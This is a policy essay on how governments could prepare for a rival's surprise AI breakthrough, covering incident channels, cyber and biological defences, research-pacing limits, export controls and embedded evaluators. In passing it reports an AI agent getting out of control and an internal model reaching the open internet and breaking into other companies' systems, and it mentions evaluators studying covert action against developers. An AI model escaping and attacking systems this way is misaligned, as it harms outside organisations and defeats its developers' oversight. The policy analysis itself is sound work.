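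The channel was still unfinished two months later. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the governments still had to settle the channel's details in the following days. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. Trump said at the same summit that the United States led the world in superintelligence and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

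Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to cover events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

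Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent got out of control and damaged a Chinese data centre, Beijing might take it for sabotage, and a prompt explanation could help avert retaliation. But nothing announced so far obliges either country to report a training run or a new algorithm. A government that suspected a breakthrough could use the channel to ask, but its rival would probably deny having made one even if it had, so the answer would be useful only if the government could check it.

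## Security policy that does not depend on advance warning

A government that can't check whether a rival has made a breakthrough can still prepare for one by making a cautious assumption: the first sign will be the use of the new capability, such as a wave of computer break-ins that no known tool could have carried out. Under that assumption, a policy is adequate if it keeps the damage tolerable even when nobody has had time to respond.

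Chan and colleagues come close to the same principle. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. But activating them would still depend on some kind of warning.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote for the American think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress), sets out different criteria. A policy should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks never materialise. It should not penalise cautious companies and countries, and it should not create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

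A policy meets the cost criterion if it is worth having even if no breakthrough comes, but it may still fail if one comes without warning. A stockpile of respirators is worth having in the first case and works in the second. A plan that starts when officials see a rival cross some threshold may be cheap, but it does nothing if they don't see it.

### Submarines, silos and software

Nuclear planners have long faced a similar problem. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A surprise attack could destroy missiles in fixed silos, so to use them, a president might have to launch while the enemy's warheads were still in the air, trusting warnings from radars and satellites. Submarines at sea would probably survive the attack, so a president who relied on them could wait until the attack was confirmed.

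Defences against AI would also let a government wait. In the earlier sabotage example, defences that prevented more than about a sixth of the damage from a real breakthrough, cutting the loss from 100 to below about 83, would make waiting the better choice even if the government expected no clearer evidence.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weak in other respects. Nuclear-armed submarines protect a country by threatening retaliation, but patching a network only limits what an attacker can do. There is also far more to defend, because a navy hides a few submarines while a country has thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies, many of them privately owned. Nuclear planners know what a warhead does, but nobody can say in advance what an AI breakthrough would be good at, and its uses might include helping a rival find submarines.

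Unlike a nuclear explosion, a rival's use of a new AI system could go unnoticed for years, much as Germany never worked out that the Allies were reading its Enigma messages. The most useful defences therefore work continuously, whether or not anyone suspects an attack.

### Defences that stay in place

Software is the easiest place to start, because defenders can use AI too. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak use advanced models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. IFP proposes a larger, three-year national effort, Operation Patchlight. It would search open-source code for flaws and give the defenders of critical infrastructure AI security tools and free computing. A second project, the Great Refactor, would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of memory errors. IFP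 thinks the project could secure the most important software libraries before 2030 and save billions of dollars in cybersecurity costs.

These projects take years, and attackers improve in the meantime. IFP estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about eight months. It expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare. Owners may also be slow to install a fix that an AI system found in minutes. Chan and colleagues note that risks and defences could keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, but that human organisations could still slow defenders down.

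Biology is harder to defend. AI can supply the knowledge that attackers mainly lack, but it can't quickly build the factories and equipment that defenders mainly need. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself, whereas people have to make, deliver and inject each dose of vaccine. How much AI helps a novice is still disputed. According to IFP, the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have since improved on every biology benchmark.

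IFP wants Congress to require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and the sequences they ask for. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) explains that such physical checks are useful because rules for model developers can't capture some dangerous capabilities that come from outside the model, for instance from combining it with sensitive biological data. Screening works the same way whether the customer had help from a public model, a secret one or none at all.

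IFP proposes a federal early-warning system for pathogens, at $80 million a year. It would add genetic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and clinics, so that laboratories could spot previously unknown diseases. Because the system would detect outbreaks rather than track a rival's progress in AI, it would still work if an AI breakthrough came as a complete surprise. IFP also proposes stockpiling respirators and medicines, keeping factories ready to produce new ones, and testing equipment that cleans indoor air.

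Fallback systems limit the damage when other defences fail. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records, and a power company can keep staff who know how to run a substation by hand. The cost is mostly spare equipment and regular training, which managers are tempted to cut after a few years without an incident. A fallback also restores the old system's flaws, so the attacker may be able to break in again. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a tension in definitions of resilience between coping, which preserves the existing system, and adaptation, which changes it. After a breakthrough, a country would need to keep its existing systems running until it could change them.

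Nobody yet knows how well such defences would work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to build resilience to AI uneven and largely untested. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* suggests that governments first define the outcome they want, then work out how a shock would cause harm and measure the capacities that would limit the harm. These measurements could reveal gaps, but disconnecting a hospital's network for a day as a drill would probably reveal more.

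### Decisions made before the emergency

Even good defences need someone to make decisions during an attack. After the first Soviet atomic test, the American government took about four months to decide on its main response. Leaders can shorten this delay by agreeing beforehand who will do what and giving those people the authority to start.

Authorizing a response in advance shortens only the time needed to decide. In the earlier case, a government needs one month to assess a signal, four months to decide and twelve to act. Cutting the decision to a week reduces the total from 17 months to about 13. To respond within three months, the government must also buy the equipment and train the staff in advance.

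Chan and colleagues recommend that governments maintain emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including ones that cause mass unemployment, international instability or a loss of control over AI. They also recommend war games, and arrangements with AI companies and data centre operators to pause particular research workloads.

IFP would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, do the planning. CAISI would draft guidelines with "if-then" commitments, in which a certain level of capability or risk triggers a response that government and industry have already worked out. One example of a trigger is an AI system discovering an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system such as RSA. IFP doesn't expect anyone to follow the guidelines exactly, and thinks most of their value comes from the planning itself. It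 recommends that CAISI have a budget of at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184, which would also cover the centre's other work.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends AI companies' practice of publishing rough if-then commitments early and improving them through use. Detailed rules might be wrong if governments wrote them now, and waiting for mature research could take decades. The same reasoning supports having a rough emergency plan over having none. But a company can correct its commitments after each new model, whereas a government might first use its plan in a real emergency, so it has to gain experience through rehearsals.

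If the plan concerns a rival's AI, it also needs a trigger that officials can observe, because they can't test a rival's secret model against a threshold as they could a domestic one. Compute monitoring would often raise false alarms, so leaders could reasonably let an alarm trigger only minor, reversible steps, such as extra network checks, and save disruptive steps, such as disconnecting a payment system, for a confirmed attack.

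### Slowing automated research all the time

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider, among other measures, a limit on how far capabilities can increase within a given period. Such a limit on the pace of research is meant to create time whether or not anyone detects a threat.

Suppose that such a limit held progress to twice the recent pace. In about 40 per cent of Forethought's simulations, an unrestricted developer makes three years of progress within four months. Under the limit, that progress would take 18 months, leaving 14 more months to patch software, test the new models and make decisions. The limit would not depend on anyone recognising the start of the acceleration, but someone would have to measure progress continuously and make developers stop when they reached it.

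A limit on scale, such as a government cap on the number of chips a company uses for automated research, would be easier to check than a limit on progress. But a breakthrough would defeat the cap by letting the same chips do far more research. A limit on progress avoids this problem if officials can measure progress well in each dangerous skill, not only on a broad index.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. IFP considers the term "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. Experts would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift chips and researchers to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences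 or spreading existing AI more widely. IFP doesn't think current levels of automation justify this yet. Because its version would apply only after a company crossed a threshold, it would be less burdensome than a permanent limit, but it depends on someone noticing the crossing.

The main drawback of any limit is that it would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Nobody knows how much harm that delay would do. IFP argues that pacing need not slow innovation overall, because the chips and researchers would move to other useful work. That seems plausible for a narrow limit but less so for a broad one.

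The limit's greatest weakness is that it binds only developers subject to it. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of a rival and a domestic law holds them to the recent pace. If the rival speeds up to three times that pace, it catches up in four months. An international limit would avoid this, but each country would need to verify that the other was complying.

IFP estimates that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for this. It proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund prototypes. A suitable test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. In one proposed contest, teams would each receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements on its use. They could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. IFP acknowledges that no contest could match the effort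 a hostile state would put into cheating.

### Keeping a lead and sharing defences

A government can also reduce its risk by making sure its own side usually reaches new capabilities first. Domestic developers can then learn what a capability does and help others prepare before a rival has it.

IFP puts the American lead over China at about eight months in model capabilities and the American advantage in access to compute at about tenfold. The advantage in producing compute is 50-fold to 100-fold. IFP says the advantage in access is smaller because the United States approves some chip sales, does too little to stop smuggling, lets chip factories abroad supply suspected Chinese front companies, and allows Chinese developers to rent American chips through the cloud. It estimates that tighter controls could raise the advantage in access to well over 100-fold and add several months to the lead.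 Preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate that IFP cites.

IFP says the lead might grow to more than two years in the best case. That seems optimistic, because the present eight months and the seven from preventing distillation add up to 15, so other measures would have to add at least nine more.

A lead in compute gives some protection against a secret algorithm, because a rival needs a larger gain in efficiency to overcome a hundredfold lead than a tenfold one. This is a good argument for a large lead, but it does not apply to a rival that wants only one narrow capability and has enough chips for it.

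A lead is also easy to lose through theft. IFP says that well-resourced states can already steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, and that AI companies can't stop them. IFP wants the government to build a highly secure data centre to protect the most sensitive models. RAND estimates that a trial facility would cost $37 million to $50 million and a full one $277 million to $345 million. Export controls also complicate diplomacy. IFP recommends both tighter controls and talks with China about AI risks, but China used the first such talks to complain about the controls.

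Sharing early access with defenders helps more people benefit from whatever lead exists. Under Project Glasswing and a 30-day early-access programme run by the US government, defenders can use a new model to find flaws before attackers get it. Even the faster response considered earlier would take 90 days, so many owners would still be patching when the model went on sale. Sharing the model widely is also risky because it can help attackers. If a rival makes the breakthrough in secret, domestic defenders have no comparable model to share.

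### Reporting duties and embedded evaluators

Governments can get much better information about their own companies than about a rival's. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments require companies to report on the automation of research to the government and to outside auditors. Companies would also have to explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role in research and how people supervise those systems. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could place independent evaluators inside some companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors.

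Several bills in Congress would cover part of this. IFP summarises three of them:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model, without prompting, shows that it can substantially speed up AI research.
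- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report dangers to public safety or national security.

According to IFP, existing laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems. IFP supports legally requiring companies to report on risks and incidents, but would let them decide whether to publish data on research automation. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also let companies withhold the data most likely to reveal an acceleration.

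Embedded evaluators could see more than any report contains. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave.

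The terms fall short of what Altman promised. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently, though they may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

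This is still better than what came before. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site in total and handed much of their analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over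 what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

The OpenAI assessments mostly examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, not whether research is accelerating, which is a more basic limit on their use as warning. They may also be too short, and their reports may come too late. In the earlier case where the pace of research rose tenfold within nine weeks, a six-week visit could end before the rise began, and a report after four months could appear when it was over. To give useful warning, an evaluator would need to stay permanently, see the company's research data and report directly to an official who could act. IFP's proposal to station CAISI staff inside the companies comes closer.

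Independent evaluation is voluntary for now. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies and outside evaluators consider the science of evaluation far from sufficient to guarantee that AI systems behave as people intend.

None of this reveals much about a rival state's laboratories. It helps indirectly, because officials who know what domestic models can do also know roughly what a rival could do later. If the rival is eight months behind, officials have time for a three-month response but not a 12-month one. If the rival is ahead, they get no warning. For direct evidence, IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies form a joint organisation focused on Chinese technology. It would use human sources and intercepts to gather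 information on AI companies, their suppliers and their regulators, though like any espionage, this could fail.

### Monitoring or defence?

Suppose a government has a fixed sum to spend on monitoring, standing defence or both, and would lose 100 from a rival's breakthrough if it spent nothing. The table gives its loss in three situations: an early warning, which leaves time for a full response; a late warning, which leaves time for part of one; and no warning, where the first sign of the breakthrough is an attack. All the numbers are invented.

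| How the government spends the money | Early warning | Late warning | No warning | Expected loss if early warning is likely | Expected loss if early warning is unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on monitoring | 20 | 70 | 100 | 38 | 86 |
| All on standing defence | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Half on each | 30 | 55 | 70 | 39 | 63 |

"Likely" means a 70 per cent chance of an early warning, 20 per cent of a late one and 10 per cent of none. "Unlikely" means a 10 per cent chance of an early warning, 20 per cent of a late one and 70 per cent of none. The defence row stays at 60 because a government that spends nothing on monitoring can't see the signals and so doesn't benefit from them.

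Monitoring can be much better or much worse than the alternative, depending on how likely early warning is. If warning comes either early or not at all, monitoring is the better choice only when the chance of early warning is above 50 per cent. Of the four kinds of jump compared earlier, only the one that needed a new data centre gave enough notice for a 12-month response. A government worried mainly about better algorithms or inference scaling should therefore expect to be closer to the last column.

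Dividing the money comes close to the best result in both cases, assuming half the defence budget buys three-quarters of the protection. That assumption is reasonable if the government fixes the worst weaknesses first. If protection were proportional to spending, dividing the money would work less well.

False alarms make monitoring less attractive. The system in the earlier example gives about two false alarms for every breakthrough. If responding to each false alarm costs 5, monitoring is better only if the chance of an early warning exceeds about 62 per cent. Defences are useful even in years without a breakthrough. Patched software keeps out ordinary criminals, and a system that detects engineered diseases also detects natural ones.

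### Could any defence withstand a large enough jump?

Critics can object that a sufficiently advanced AI would get past any defenses a government had built in advance. Chan and colleagues warn that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think everyone else. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) expects growing AI capabilities to undermine societies' existing resilience.

The objection is right about defences that rely on staying ahead of attackers. A network secured against attackers four times as capable as today's would stay ahead for ten months if AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months, as IFP estimates. A sudden tenfold jump would end that lead immediately. These figures are only a rough guide, since doubling measured capability may not double the chance of breaking in.

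Other defences depend less on how clever the attacker is. Rust prevents certain memory errors in code that follows its rules, so even a better attacker has to find another kind of flaw. A remote attacker can't send commands to a valve that someone has to turn by hand. A good respirator filters an airborne virus whether a person or an AI designed the virus. Chan and colleagues add that even a superhuman AI may need time for experiments and supply chains before it can produce new technologies, so a rival might not be able to turn a breakthrough into new weapons immediately.

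Monitoring would have much the same problem with the largest jumps. The table's low loss after an early warning assumes that the government can respond effectively, and many of the possible responses are the same defences put in place faster. If no defence would work, the government would have to bargain with the rival, sabotage the project or try to catch up. The objection is therefore a better argument for slowing automated research than for moving money from defence to monitoring. Defence and slowing research also complement each other, since IFP expects stronger defences to raise the level of risk at which slowing research becomes necessary.

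### The cost and dangers of permanent readiness

Another objection is that governments can't afford to be ready all the time. The standing defence in the table reduces the loss from a breakthrough from 100 to 60, so if the chance of a breakthrough is 5 per cent a year, it saves an average of 2 a year. Unless it has other benefits, it is worth having only if it costs less per year than 2 per cent of the damage that an undefended country would suffer.

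Some useful measures are cheap by this standard. The pathogen monitoring system and CAISI's proposed budget would together cost $164 million a year, about 3 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Replacing insecure equipment across hospitals, utilities and local governments would cost far more, and owners would have to pay much of it. Governments can spread that cost over years by improving security as owners replace old systems.

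Some measures are easier for a government to abuse than others. A government needs few new powers to patch software or stockpile respirators. Limits on research would give it much more control, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except one it favours. Emergency powers agreed in advance carry a similar risk, because an official could declare an emergency for political reasons.

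Chan and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Governments could publish the rules their own AI systems follow, require those systems to obey the law, and buy AI tools that help other branches of government check the executive. Citizens and civil society would also need AI good enough to detect and challenge unlawful uses. For emergency powers, legislators could add expiry dates and require that someone other than the official who would use the powers decide whether to declare an emergency.

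Having no plan also risks abuse. IFP expects that if AI research began to cause serious harm, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with badly designed or draconian measures, such as a ban on AI data centres. Legislators have time to debate the limits of emergency powers if they write them before a crisis, but they probably would not have that time after an attack.
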